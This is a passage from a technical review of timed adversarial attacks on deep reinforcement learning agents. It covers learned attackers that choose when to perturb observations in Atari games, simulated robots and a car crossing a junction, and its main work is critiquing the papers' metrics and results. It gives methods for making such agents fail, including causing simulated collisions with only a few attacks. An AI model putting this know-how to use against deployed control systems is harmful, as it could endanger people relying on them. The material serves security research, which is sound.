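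An evolutionary algorithm can also evolve the attacker instead of the schedule. Dong and colleagues cite attackers evolved against the changing policies of several agents. In a timing attack, each candidate would be a rule that takes the current observation and the remaining budget and returns "attack" or "wait". Such a rule could respond to random events during an episode, but scoring each candidate would still take at least one full episode.

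## How is an attacker trained to choose both the moment and the action it forces?

An evolved timing rule gets a single score for a whole episode. Reinforcement learning can use the reward from every step, and it can treat a victim with a fixed policy as part of the attacker's environment. Sun and colleagues use this approach to train a second agent, the antagonist, to choose when to attack and which action to force.

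### How the antagonist learns

At each step, the antagonist's neural network takes in the state and produces two outputs:

$$u^{\mathrm{adv}}(s_t) = (p_t, a'_t)$$

The attacker uses $p_t$ to decide whether to attack and $a'_t$ as the action to force. If $p_t$ exceeds 0.5 and the antagonist has made fewer attacks in the episode than its budget N, the attacker perturbs the observation so that the victim takes $a'_t$. Otherwise the victim acts as usual. All values of $p_t$ above 0.5 have the same effect.

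The Carlini-Wagner method computes the perturbations that fool the victim's network. The antagonist's task is much smaller because it doesn't have to learn this. The Atari victims take four 80 × 80-pixel images as input, so an attacker that chose the whole perturbed observation would have to output 25,600 numbers at every step. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* divides the work in a similar way. A learned part of its attacker proposes a direction in which to push the victim's policy, and the other part computes a perturbation that does so. This attacker was significantly more efficient than earlier learned attackers in environments with large state spaces.

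Sun and colleagues train the antagonist as follows:

1. Start with random network weights, and set an attack counter to zero at the beginning of each episode.
2. At each step, run the network to get $p_t$ and $a'_t$.
3. If $p_t > 0.5$ and the counter is below N, perturb the observation to force $a'_t$ and add one to the counter. Otherwise leave the observation alone.
4. Let the victim act, and give the antagonist the negative of the victim's reward.
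5. Store the state, both outputs, the reward and the next state, and use the stored data to update the network.

In Breakout the victim's reward is never negative, so the antagonist's reward is never positive. The best it can do is end the victim's life before more bricks break. Suppose the victim would normally break 30 more bricks before missing the ball, and a well-timed attack makes it miss after 2. The antagonist's reward on the attacked steps may be 0 with or without the attack, but its later rewards add up to −2 instead of −30 before discounting. The learning algorithm credits that difference to the earlier steps that led to it.

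Learning to wait may be hard at first. Suppose an untrained antagonist is limited to N = 3 attacks and attacks at random on half of all steps. The chance that it still has an attack left after 30 steps is about one in 2.3 million, so it would learn almost nothing about later moments until it learned to attack less often. Sun and colleagues don't discuss this problem. A real network's early choices are probably less random than coin flips, which would make the problem milder.

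### What the antagonist needs

The antagonist attack needs no prediction model, hand-written danger score or threshold on predicted damage. It also needs little computation during the attack, because it runs the network once per step and one Carlini-Wagner optimisation at each attacked step, without simulating future states.

The reward replaces the danger score. The antagonist observes rewards in actual episodes, so it avoids the prediction errors that made the reward unsuitable for the critical point attack. But it still relies on a reward that falls when the victim is in trouble, and such a reward may not be available outside a simulator.

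Most of the computation moves into training. Sun and colleagues trained their antagonists for 8 million frames on tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. That is nearly nine hours of simulated movement if each frame is one step of about 4 milliseconds. They also trained a separate antagonist for each N from 1 to 5. If each took 8 million frames, one task used 40 million, twice the data used to train each prediction model. The critical point attacker can reuse its prediction model for any burst length.

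An antagonist has to train against the victim or a close copy of it, whereas a prediction model can learn from old recordings. Sun and colleagues trained their Atari antagonists with PPO but do not report how many frames the training took.

### How many attacks were enough?

For each task, Sun and colleagues looked for a number of attacks that reduced the victim's reward significantly, averaging over 20 random seeds:

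| Task | Victim's training | Antagonist attack | Critical point attack | Strategically-timed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | A3C | 3 steps per life | 2 | 6 |
| Breakout | A3C | 3 steps per life | 2 | 5 |
| InvertedPendulum (balancing a pole) | PPO | 2 steps | – | – |
| Hopper (one leg) | PPO | 1 step | – | – |
| HalfCheetah (running on two legs) | PPO | 5 steps | – | – |
| Walker2d (walking on two legs) | PPO | 3 steps | – | – |

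In the Atari games, the antagonist needed one more step than the critical point attack. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the antagonist having to explore without any knowledge of the game. It still needed only about half as many steps as the strategically-timed attack, and no one had to define which ball positions were dangerous.

The MuJoCo results are harder to interpret because they have no baselines. The strategically-timed attack can't handle the robots' continuous actions, and Sun and colleagues didn't try random or evenly spaced attacks. A single attack toppled Hopper, which could mean that the antagonist found a rare weak moment, or that a one-legged robot falls over whenever an attacker forces a violent movement. Forcing the same movement at random moments would distinguish between these explanations.

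How an episode ends probably explains some of the differences between robots. In the standard versions of these tasks, an episode stops when Hopper or Walker2d falls or the pendulum tips over, so one fall costs the victim all its later reward. HalfCheetah has no such rule. It can stumble, recover and keep earning, which may be why it took the most attacks. (The paper's abstract puts all four MuJoCo tasks at "fewer than 5 steps", but HalfCheetah needed exactly 5.)

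Sun and colleagues conclude that the antagonist can break a robot's policy "within 20ms". This figure counts only the five attacked steps, at 4 milliseconds each, and excludes the time the antagonist spends waiting to attack, which could be most of the episode.

The paper also doesn't explain how the attacker forces an action on a robot. If the victim chooses from a discrete set of actions, the attacker can make the forced action the network's highest output. But a Hopper victim outputs three joint torques, which together make up one action, so this method doesn't apply. An attacker could instead minimise the distance between the victim's torques and the target torques, but might not match them exactly. The paper reports no perturbation sizes, so it's unclear how visible these few attacks were.

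### An antagonist that can't count

The antagonist sees only the state, so it doesn't know its remaining budget.

With N = 1 this costs nothing, because the antagonist's choices only matter while it still has its one attack. The Hopper result is therefore unaffected. With more attacks, the three-step example used earlier for the planning problem gives an idea of the loss. Each step offers 10 damage with probability 0.2 and 2 damage otherwise, and the attacker has two attacks:

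| What the attacker can see | Best expected damage |
|---|---|
| Offer, step number and remaining budget | 8.736 |
| Offer and step number | 8.48 |
| Offer only, always treating the same offer the same way | 7.2 |

The second attacker makes a mistake when the offer at step 2 is only 2. It should accept with two attacks left and refuse with one, but it can't tell how many it has left. The attacker that sees only the offer loses much more. A MuJoCo antagonist is in a similar position to that attacker, because a robot's state normally contains joint positions and speeds but no clock. In Breakout, the missing bricks at least give some indication of how far the game has gone.

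Training a separate antagonist for each attack limit N helps a little, because one trained with five attacks can learn to be less selective about when to attack than one trained with two. Not seeing the remaining budget may do little harm when the attacker rarely reaches the limit. Fan and colleagues found that their attacker on a driving agent made about three attacks per episode under different limits. Some later attackers on driving agents receive the remaining budget as an input.

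The missing budget counter also affects training. Once the budget runs out, the antagonist may keep producing $p_t > 0.5$, and the algorithm stores these attempts as ordinary decisions even though they had no effect. The same screen can then lead to very different outcomes for a reason the network can't observe, so it has to learn from their average.

According to *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), another weakness of attackers that learn from future rewards is that they don't capture the dependencies between time steps when they generate perturbations.

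### Splitting the attacker in two

The forced action raises a similar problem. In a 400-step episode with five attacks, the antagonist outputs an action to force at every step, but the game uses only five of them. Sun and colleagues' algorithm stores all 400.

PPO and similar methods adjust the network so that outputs followed by a good result become more likely. If a policy chooses the switch and the forced action independently given the state, each update has two parts:

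$$\nabla \log \pi(p_t, a'_t \mid s_t) = \nabla \log \pi_{\mathrm{when}}(p_t \mid s_t) + \nabla \log \pi_{\mathrm{what}}(a'_t \mid s_t)$$

The algorithm multiplies both the timing term and the action term by an estimate of how well things went afterwards. When the attacker waits, the proposed action has no effect on what follows, so the action term averages out to zero over many episodes but adds noise to any one batch of data. With five attacks in 400 steps, nearly 99% of the samples for the forced action are noise.

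*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning With Decoupled Adversarial Policy* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2023) trains a switch policy to decide whether to attack and a lure policy to decide which action to induce. Because the lure policy's output is irrelevant when the switch policy chooses to wait, the training method clips and pads the recorded trajectories before learning from them. It then updates both policies with a variant of PPO called decoupled PPO.

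Mo and colleagues also avoid computing new perturbations during play by having the attacker look them up in a database built in advance. The entries are universal perturbations, each meant to work on many different observations. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, had already used precomputed perturbations to lure Atari agents into following another policy, and pointed out that this makes the attack fast enough for real time. Tekgul and colleagues measured an online computation time of about 0.027 milliseconds for their universal perturbations, while a game running at 60 frames per second leaves about 17 milliseconds per frame.

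A universal perturbation is less precise than one from the Carlini-Wagner method, which fits each perturbation to the victim's current screen. A stored pattern has to work on screens that weren't seen when it was computed, so some attempts to force an action will fail. If the attacker uses the database of stored patterns during training, the lure policy can learn to avoid actions that the patterns rarely induce, and the switch policy can learn to skip moments when they don't work. An attacker that plans its moments first and computes the perturbations later doesn't get this feedback.

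### ATS-O2A learns only the forced action

In *ATS-O2A*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) object that Sun and colleagues' attacks limit the number of attacked moments and so miss critical moments that come later. Their method has no attack budget. It uses a threshold rule and a check on the victim's next action to decide when to attack, and it trains a network only to pick the forced action.

The threshold rule attacks when

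$$C(t) = \alpha\,(\pi_{\max} - \pi_{\min}) + \beta\,(\pi_{\max} - \bar{\pi})$$

exceeds a fixed value. Here $\pi_{\max}$, $\pi_{\min}$ and $\bar{\pi}$ are the highest, lowest and average probabilities that the victim gives to its actions. The α term is the score of the strategically-timed attack, and Li and colleagues add the β term to capture differences among all the actions. But the probabilities always add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the number of actions. With n actions and the weights Li and colleagues chose, α = β = 0.5, the score becomes

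$$C(t) = \pi_{\max} - \tfrac{1}{2}\pi_{\min} - \tfrac{1}{2n}$$

The last term is a constant, so the new score mostly measures how likely the favourite action is and doesn't depend on the middle actions.

The threshold for each game is set so that 20% of scores exceed it, which gives 0.016 in Pong and 0.13 in Breakout. A DQN playing Pong with six actions passes 0.016 even if its softmax probabilities only range from 0.16 to 0.18, which is close to an even split. The rule finds the moments when the agent's preferences are strongest in a particular game, but it doesn't test whether those preferences are strong enough to matter.

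At each moment selected for a possible attack, the attacker runs the game forward one step with the victim's normal action and one step with the forced action, starting from the same state. If the victim's next action would be the same in both cases, the attacker cancels the attack. ATS-O2A therefore looks one step ahead without a learned prediction model, but in practice it needs a simulator that can save and restore the game.

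The check can cancel attacks that would do damage and approve attacks that do none. Suppose the ball is falling to the left and the paddle needs to move left for the next two steps to reach it. If the attacker forces a move to the right, the victim still chooses left afterwards, as it would have without the attack, so the check cancels an attack that would have made the victim lose a life. Now suppose the paddle is already in position with time to spare. If the attacker forces a move to the left, the victim moves right to correct it instead of staying put. Its next action has changed, so the check approves the attack even though it does no damage.

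The forced action comes from a network that Li and colleagues trained for 100 episodes on the negative of the game's reward. When this network plays Pong on its own, it loses by close to 21 points, so it has learned to lose. But playing badly for a whole game is different from making one damaging move before a good player takes over again. A player that controls every step can miss the ball by moving away now or one step later. If the victim regains control at the next step, only one of these moves may cause a miss.

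### Did ATS-O2A beat simpler attacks?

Li and colleagues tested ATS-O2A on five Atari games, with victims trained by DQN and A2C, an algorithm closely related to A3C. They compared it with the strategically-timed attack and with a uniform attack, which spreads its perturbations evenly over the episode. To judge damage and sparsity together, they invented an index:

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(f_{\mathrm{suc}} - f_{\mathrm{total}}) + \Delta R\right]$$

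where $f_{\mathrm{suc}}$ is the attack success rate, $f_{\mathrm{total}}$ is the attack rate and ΔR is the share of the victim's possible loss that the attack achieved. An attack that always succeeds, costs the victim everything and needs almost no steps scores close to 1. The table gives F for perturbations computed with projected gradient descent, for DQN and A2C victims in that order:

| Game | Uniform | Strategically-timed | ATS-O2A |
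|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.653 / 0.677 | 0.886 / 0.524 | 0.951 / 0.887 |
| Breakout | 0.712 / 0.705 | 0.795 / 0.373 | 0.971 / 0.902 |
| Q*bert | 0.693 / 0.683 | 0.922 / 0.714 | 0.947 / 0.884 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.550 / 0.560 | 0.573 / 0.393 | 0.677 / 0.483 |
| Space Invaders | 0.555 / 0.576 | 0.664 / 0.612 | 0.718 / 0.618 |

Li and colleagues repeated this with the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini-Wagner method, for 30 settings in all. ATS-O2A beat the strategically-timed attack in every setting. It beat the uniform attack in 24, tied it in one and lost to it in five, all five with A2C victims. In 13 of the 15 A2C settings, the uniform attack, which is the simplest schedule, also beat the strategically-timed attack, which uses a threshold on the victim's preferences.

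The high scores do imply fairly sparse attacks. Neither the success rate nor ΔR can exceed 1, so an F of 0.971 in Breakout means the attacker perturbed at most about 6% of steps on average. For Pong's 0.951, the limit is about 10%. The actual rates could be lower, but Sun and colleagues' counts of two or three steps per life are on a different scale, and nobody has run the two methods under the same conditions.

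F is also a poor measure of sparse attacks. An attacker who changes one action in a long episode without reducing the victim's return has a success rate of 1, an attack rate near 0 and an F of about 0.5, which is higher than 12 of the 15 scores that the strategically-timed attack got against A2C victims. Cutting the attack rate from 6% to 1% raises F by only 0.025. F may also favour ATS-O2A, because the check cancels attacks that don't change the victim's next action, and Li and colleagues count the remaining ones as successful.

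The raw scores are more mixed. With fast gradient sign perturbations, ATS-O2A cut the DQN victim's Ms. Pac-Man score from 1,784 to 10, while the other two attacks left it at 350 or more. But ATS-O2A was the weakest attack on the DQN victim in Space Invaders, where it left a score of 310, compared with 260 for the uniform attack and 145 for the strategically-timed one. It was also the weakest against the A2C victim in Ms. Pac-Man. Li and colleagues caution that the three attacks perturbed different shares of steps, so these scores aren't a like-for-like comparison either.

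The ATS-O2A experiments didn't test the method's parts separately, so its improvement over the strategically-timed attack could come from the new score, the check or the learned action. Giving the strategically-timed attack the same learned action would show how much the timing contributes. The experiments also left out the antagonist attack, which learns its timing, so the results can't show whether learning when to attack is better than using a threshold.

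## What does an attacker learn when it decides only whether to attack?

One way to isolate the value of timing is to fix a perturbation method, such as the fast gradient sign method, in advance, so that the attacker decides only whether to use it at each step. This learning problem is much smaller than the antagonist's, which also includes choosing which action to force.

Let k = 1 mean attack and k = 0 mean wait, and let δ(s) be the perturbation that the fixed method produces in state s. The attacker's Q-values are

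$$Q_{\mathrm{att}}(s,k) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(s + k\,\delta(s))}\left[\, r_{\mathrm{att}} + \gamma \max_{k'} Q_{\mathrm{att}}(s',k') \right]$$

where $r_{\mathrm{att}}$ is the attacker's own reward. It attacks when $Q_{\mathrm{att}}(s,1)$ is the larger of the two. The perturbation method sits inside the expectation, so the attacker also learns where its perturbations fail and can skip those moments. It can't ask for a different wrong action when the method produces a harmless one.

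### Deep-Attack and its reward

*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) points out that existing timing rules contradict each other. The strategically-timed attack perturbs when the victim strongly prefers one action. Other rules, designed for stealth, perturb only when the variance of the victim's Q-values is low, which is when the choice of action hardly matters. Both kinds need a hand-set threshold.

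Deep-Attack replaces the threshold with a Q-learning attacker that has two actions, attack or do nothing, and trains for 10 million steps. Its reward has the same form as the index F, which Li and colleagues used a year later to judge ATS-O2A:

$$R = \alpha\,(f_{\mathrm{suc}} - f_{\mathrm{total}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta R, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

The success rate minus the attack rate is the short-term part, and ΔR is the long-term part. In one published Pong case, the success rate is 0.98, the attack rate 0.04 and the long-term part 0.77, so

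$$R = 0.5 \times (0.98 - 0.04) + 0.5 \times 0.77 = 0.855$$

or about 0.86.

Under this reward, perturbing an extra 1% of steps is worthwhile if it causes more than an extra 1% of the possible loss in score. Suppose a Pong episode lasts 1,250 steps and the victim can fall from 21 points ahead to 21 behind. One point is about 2.4% of the possible loss, so the attacker would accept almost 30 extra attacks to win it. Sun and colleagues needed two or three attacked steps to make the paddle miss, so the penalty for attacking is mild.

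The success rate $f_{\mathrm{suc}}$ gives the attacker a conflicting incentive. A small perturbation changes the victim's action most easily when the victim is nearly indifferent between actions, and the change then usually does no harm. The attacker can therefore raise $f_{\mathrm{suc}}$ by attacking at these moments, and only the long-term part of the reward favours damaging ones. A reward with no success term would avoid this conflict and still discourage failed attacks, since they do no damage and raise the attack rate.

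### A penalty and a hard cap are different problems

The antagonist has a hard cap, so it can't attack again after using its N attacks. Deep-Attack can perturb as often as it likes but pays for it. The simplest version of such a penalty charges a fixed price λ per attack, and the attacker maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{damage} - \lambda \cdot \text{number of attacks}\right]$$

When every attack carries the same penalty, the attacker's state doesn't need to include how many attacks it has made. An attacker with a capped number of attacks has to track how many remain, as in the recursion for the best attack.

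The three-step example shows how the two limits differ. Each step offers 10 damage with probability 0.2 and 2 damage otherwise.

| Limit on the attacker | Attacks per episode | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap of one attack, best timing | always 1 | 5.904 |
| Price of 5 per attack | 0 to 3, average 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Price of 1 per attack | always 3 | 10.8 |

With a penalty of 5 per attack, the attacker does slightly more damage than the capped attacker with 40% fewer attacks on average. It does this by attacking two or three times in the 10.4% of episodes that offer more than one 10, and not at all in about half the episodes. A capped attacker can't move attacks from an episode where they would do little damage to one where they would do more. Comparing the average attack rate of a penalised attacker with the fixed limit of a capped one therefore favours the penalised attacker.

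The choice among a cap on attacks, a limit on their average number, and a penalty for each one depends on what restrains the attacker. If a monitor raises an alarm at the fourth anomaly, a cap fits and a limit on the average is useless. If each attack uses computing time or energy, a penalty fits better.

Researchers can still trace out different attack budgets by varying the penalty per attack. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) does this for an attacker who jams the commands sent to a controlled machine. The paper calls the sweep a Lagrangian traversal of the count budget, meaning that each penalty corresponds to some number of jams. But this method can skip budgets. In the example, every penalty between 2 and 10 gives the same behaviour, and below 2 the attacker jumps straight to three attacks. The paper's penalty also grows with the square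 of the recent average jam length, so it isn't constant per jam.

Deep-Attack's penalty per attack isn't constant either, because the attack rate is the number of attacks divided by the episode's length. Ten attacks lower the reward by 0.005 in a 1,000-step episode and by 0.025 in a 200-step one, so an attacker that ends the game early is penalized more for each attack.

A penalty also avoids a problem with the antagonist, which learns from steps after its last attack. *STA* (2026), a capped attack on driving agents, avoids this problem by ending the training episode when the attack budget runs out.

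### Did learning the timing beat a schedule?

Li, Pan and Cambria compared Deep-Attack on five Atari games with the strategically-timed attack and the uniform attack, which spaces its perturbations evenly. Deep-Attack, the learned attacker, usually scored highest. They claim an improvement in all cases, but their results include exceptions. In Pong with fast gradient sign perturbations, Deep-Attack lost by 0.85 to 0.86. With Carlini-Wagner perturbations, it tied with the uniform attack twice.

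The ties may arise because the Carlini-Wagner method almost always produces the target action, so a uniform attack also has a success rate near 1. If both attacks ruin the victim's score too, they differ only in attack rate, which barely affects this measure or F.

The measure used to compare the attacks is also the reward that Deep-Attack trained on for 10 million steps. The uniform and strategically-timed attacks don't optimise it, although an experimenter could tune the interval between attacks for the first and the threshold β for the second to do so. A fairer comparison would tune both on the same measure, or fix the number of attacks and compare the victims' scores. Given this disadvantage, the uniform attack came notably close to Deep-Attack for a method with no knowledge of the game.

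### Transfer to other games and retrained victims

An attacker trained with Deep-Attack in one game is of little use in another. In Pong, the attacker trained on Pong scored 0.98, while the one trained on Seaquest scored 0.04. A single successful but harmless attack scores about 0.5, as it does under F, so a score near zero suggests that the Seaquest attacker hardly attacked or that its perturbations rarely changed an action.

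This is unsurprising, because a network trained to recognise a submarine running out of oxygen has learned nothing about a ball and two paddles. The strategically-timed attack carries over more easily because its score depends on the victim's action probabilities, which exist in every game, and the attacker only has to reset β. Deep-Attack needs a new training run for each game, and probably for each victim that plays it differently.

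Li, Pan and Cambria also tested adversarial retraining, in which a victim continues its training on perturbed observations, and describe their attack as robust to this defence. A white-box perturbation method adapts at once because it uses the retrained victim's new gradients, but the timing network was trained against the old victim. The attack could therefore stay strong despite poor timing, because perturbations still work at almost any step. Running a uniform attack against the same retrained victim would show whether the learned timing still helps, and training a new timing network against that victim would show how much damage remains possible.

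### When waiting does more damage than attacking

A fixed perturbation method can sometimes help the victim. For example, if a simulated robot is about to topple forwards and the victim's usual action would be a mistake, a method that pushes the action as far as possible from the usual one may save the robot. Unlike an attacker that perturbs every step, one that learns when to wait can avoid perturbing the victim at such moments.

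Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues developed this idea into the Tentative Frame Attack in *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021). The attack is for continuous control, where the victim's actions are quantities such as joint torques. They criticize earlier timing rules as heuristics without theoretical support and propose a framework for finding the optimal frames to attack. They train the timing strategy online against the victim while keeping the perturbation method (the "fixed adversary") unchanged.

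When the victim and the perturbation method are fixed, choosing which frames to attack is an ordinary MDP with the two actions whose Q-values appear above, so it has an optimal policy, which can attack in some states and wait in others. Attacking at every step is also a policy in this MDP. If the attacker's reward has no penalty for attacking, the optimal policy does at least as much damage as this full attack, and strictly more if waiting is better than attacking in some state that the victim reaches under the full attack.

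Qiaoben and colleagues report that their attack outperforms the full-timed attack, which fits this reasoning. Lin and colleagues looked for the attack rate that hurts the victim as much as the usual benchmark of perturbing every step, as if that benchmark were the upper limit. With a weak perturbation method, attacking only some steps can hurt the victim more.

The guarantee applies only to the optimal policy, and a trained policy may fall short of it. The gain also depends on how badly the fixed perturbation method performs at some steps. A better method leaves less for timing to correct, and timing would add nothing to a method that always picked the most harmful perturbation, taking the future into account. The paper appeared at *A Blessing in Disguise*, a workshop at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning that limited submissions to four pages plus appendices and had no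 official proceedings. It is promising early evidence for continuous control.

### Updating a threshold rule during the episode

*Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Qi et al., 2020) describes an attacker that learns during the episode, without a separate training phase. The attacker keeps a fixed threshold β but uses the weighted majority algorithm to adjust the score it compares with β. This algorithm combines the advice of several experts and lowers the weight of those with high losses. Each of the victim's d actions counts as an expert.

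The attacker gives every action a weight of 1 at the start. At each step it does the following:

1. Divide the weights $\bar{w}_i$ by their total to get $w_i$, and read the victim's Q-values.
2. Compute $w_i e^{-Q(s_t, a_i)}$ for each action and divide by the sum over all actions.
3. Take the highest of these numbers minus the lowest. Attack if the difference exceeds β.
4. Multiply each weight $\bar{w}_i$ by $e^{-\eta Q(s_t, a_i)}$, with $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln d / T}$, where T is the number of steps.

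The minus sign in the exponent changes which moments score highest. With four actions and equal weights, if one action has a Q-value of 5 and the rest have 0, the original strategically-timed score is 0.97 and the new one is 0.33. If one action has a Q-value of 0 and the rest have 5, the two scores swap. The new score is therefore high when one action is terrible and the others are fine, which suits an attacker who can force that action. But Yang and colleagues only add noise to the observation, and a victim misled by noise is more likely to choose a bad action when most actions are bad.

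The weights also accumulate, so the rule can attack almost continuously because of past Q-values. With four actions and T = 1,000, η is about 0.053. If one action has had a Q-value 1 point below the others for 100 steps, its weight is nearly 200 times theirs, and the score is 0.98 even when all the current Q-values are equal.

Yang and colleagues give a guarantee in terms of regret, the difference between the accumulated cost of the weighted choices and that of the best single action in hindsight. For T > 2 ln d, they bound it as

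$$\mathrm{regret}_T \leq \sqrt{2\,T \ln d}$$

With d = 4 and T = 1,000, the bound is about 53, or 0.053 per step, and the per-step value shrinks as T grows. But the bound is relative to always choosing the same action, so it doesn't show that the attacker perturbs the right steps. The weights depend on the victim's Q-values, not on whether any attack did damage.

Their black-box alternative does learn from outcomes. It samples the parameters of an attack policy from a probability distribution, runs episodes, and shifts the distribution towards the parameters that led to higher rewards. The attacker's reward is the negative absolute value of the game's reward. In Banana Collector, the victim earns +1 for a yellow banana and −1 for a blue one, so the attacker loses a point for either. It therefore learns to make the victim collect nothing, even though collecting blue bananas would lower the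 victim's score further.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm (Reacher), Banana Collector and a simulated small car. The noise came in three kinds: setting the observation to zero, blurring it with a Gaussian filter, and fast gradient sign perturbations with ε = 0.3. The table gives the victim's average reward over all three kinds, for DQN and A3C victims in that order:

| Timing | Robot arm | Banana Collector | Car |
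|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.2 / 30.1 | 12.1 / 12.1 | 1.2 / 1.1 |
| Random | 22.8 / 23.2 | 10.8 / 9.6 | 0.8 / 0.8 |
| Strategically-timed attack | 5.2 / 5.6 | 6.9 / 5.2 | 0.4 / 0.6 |
| Black-box learned timing | 6.4 / 5.2 | 7.4 / 5.3 | 0.4 / 0.6 |
| Weighted majority | 4.2 / 3.2 | 3.2 / 3.4 | 0.2 / 0.3 |

The weighted-majority rule did the most damage in all six settings. The black-box attacker, which had no access to the victim's network, did roughly as much damage as the strategically-timed attack. The random attacker could jam at most 40 times per episode, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often the other attackers jammed. Growing weights can push the score over the threshold, so the weighted-majority rule may have done the most damage partly because it attacked more often.

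### Learning how long to block a machine's commands

Haroon and colleagues compare learned timing with simpler rules more directly. Their attacker jams the channel that carries commands to a simulated pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, or a small quadrotor, and does not change the observations. While the channel is jammed, the machine repeats the last command it received. A DQN attacker chooses whether to jam and for how many ticks (0.04 or 0.05 seconds each). Its reward combines a bonus for a crash, a measure V of how far the machine is from balance, and the penalty on jamming.

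The simplest baseline jams periodically, and a greedy baseline simulates one tick ahead and jams whenever V would rise. The learned attacker crashed all four controllers on each machine in every episode. The greedy rule failed to crash a standard controller on the quadrotor in 42% of episodes, and the periodic rule failed to crash the same type of controller on the pendulum in 97%. The learned attacker also needed about 2.6 times less jamming time per crash than the greedy rule on that quadrotor, but matched it on the pendulum.

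The greedy rule ignores the delayed effects of jamming. Near balance, jamming for one tick may not raise V at all, but several such ticks in a row can push the machine out of its safe range, so the researchers left the learned attacker free to jam at those moments. The same difficulty arises when a paddle misses only after two wrong moves.

They also derive the fewest jammed ticks that could cause a crash, using a linear approximation of the machine:

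$$N^{\star} \geq \left\lceil \frac{\ln(V_{\mathrm{crit}}/V_0)}{2 \ln G_1} \right\rceil$$

Here $V_0$ is the starting value of V, $V_{\mathrm{crit}}$ is the value at the edge of the safe range, and one jammed tick can multiply V by at most $G_1^2$. For the pendulum, this gives 9 ticks. An attacker that jams in a single burst from the start needed 30 ticks to crash 95% of episodes, while the learned attacker averaged 22.7. These two figures are not directly comparable, because 22.7 is an average over crashes and 30 ticks had to be enough for nearly all starting positions.

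The learned attacker started almost immediately and learned to sustain the attack for long enough. On the pendulum and the cart, it began jamming on the first tick of every episode and continued in one block. On the quadrotor, it typically began by the second tick. Choosing when to start helps an attacker less on an unstable machine, which is always close to a dangerous moment, than in Pong, where long safe stretches separate such moments.

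## How are budget-limited attackers trained against driving agents?

A car turning at a junction is in danger for only a few seconds of its drive, so an attacker with a small budget has to attack in those seconds. Fan and colleagues trained such an attacker in *Less is More*. Like the antagonist, it chooses when to attack and which action to force, but it also observes its remaining budget.

The victim must turn left across moving traffic at a junction without lights, in the traffic simulator SUMO. It controls only the car's acceleration, between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s². It observes its own speed and heading, and the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles within 200 metres. An episode lasts at most 30 steps.

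At each step, the attacker's network receives the victim's observation $s_t$, the acceleration $a_t$ that the victim is about to choose, and the number of attacks left, $n_t$. It outputs a switch and a forced acceleration:

$$(p_t, a'_t) \sim \pi_{\mathrm{adv}}(s_t, a_t, n_t)$$

If $p_t$ is at least 0 and any budget remains, the attacker perturbs the observation to push the victim's output towards $a'_t$. Because the attacker sees $a_t$, it can avoid wasting attacks, for example when the victim is already about to pull out in front of another car.

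Fan and colleagues give the attacker a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, rather than the negative of the victim's reward, which the antagonist uses. The victim earns its speed as a fraction of the maximum at every step and loses 1 for a collision, so under that reward an attacker could do well just by making the car drive slowly.

They call the attack black-box because the attacker knows only the victim's observations and actions. But they compute the perturbations with the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, and they don't say which model's gradient these methods use. If it is the victim's, the attack is white-box.

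### Three attacks instead of seventeen

Fan and colleagues attacked four victims. One had learned with PPO, and two with soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, which are also algorithms for continuous actions. The last had learned with FNI-RL, a method designed for safe driving. An unlimited attacker, which perturbs every step, served as the main comparison. The table gives the collision rate over 100 test episodes and the average number of attacks, with fast gradient sign perturbations:

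| Victim | No attack | Unlimited attacker | Budget-limited attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.98 with 17.4 attacks | 0.96 with 2.5 attacks |
| SAC | 0.00 | 0.94 with 20.1 | 0.88 with 2.7 |
| TD3 | 0.20 | 1.00 with 17.4 | 0.94 with 2.0 |
| FNI-RL | 0.02 | 1.00 with 16.7 | 0.94 with 2.8 |

The unlimited attacker makes fewer than 30 attacks because a collision ends the episode.

Two or three attacks therefore did almost as much harm as 17 to 20, so most of the unlimited attacker's perturbations were unnecessary. It is less clear that the learned moments were better than random ones, because no baseline attacked three times at random steps. The random attack perturbs every step and forces a random acceleration, so it tests the choice of action, not the timing.

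Raising the training budget from 5 to 10 increased the collision rate from 0.86 to 0.94, although the attackers still made only about three attacks. In light traffic, where there are fewer cars to hit, the rates fell to between 0.64 and 0.84.

### The attack-efficiency score

To judge damage and sparsity together, Fan and colleagues multiply the collision rate CR by a factor that shrinks with the average number of attacks, ANA:

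$$\mathrm{AE} = \mathrm{CR} \cdot e^{-0.05 \cdot \mathrm{ANA}}$$

Each extra attack lowers the score by about 5%. With 3 attacks the factor is $e^{-0.15} \approx 0.861$, and with 30 it is $e^{-1.5} \approx 0.223$. An attacker that causes a collision in every episode but needs 30 attacks therefore scores 0.223, the same as one that uses 3 attacks and causes a collision in 26% of episodes.

The constant 0.05 is a free choice that largely determines how big the improvement looks. Against the PPO victim, the budget-limited attacker scores 0.85 and the unlimited one 0.41, a gain of 107%. With a constant of 0.01, the same results would give 0.94 and 0.82, a gain of 14%. A constant of 0.05 makes sense if each attack carries a serious risk of detection, but nobody ran a detector to measure that risk.

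The reported gains are also higher than the table supports. Fan and colleagues report an average improvement of 160% over the unlimited attacker in normal traffic, but the gains in their table average about 120%, and seven of the eight settings fall below the "at least 130%" in their list of contributions.

The score is of little use for comparing sparse attackers with each other, because if they all make about three attacks, it is the collision rate times 0.86.

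### Why a tight budget makes training unstable

*Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) reports that budget-limited attackers often learn poorly when the budget is small. An attacker with few attacks can explore little, and it learns only from collisions, which are rare early in training.

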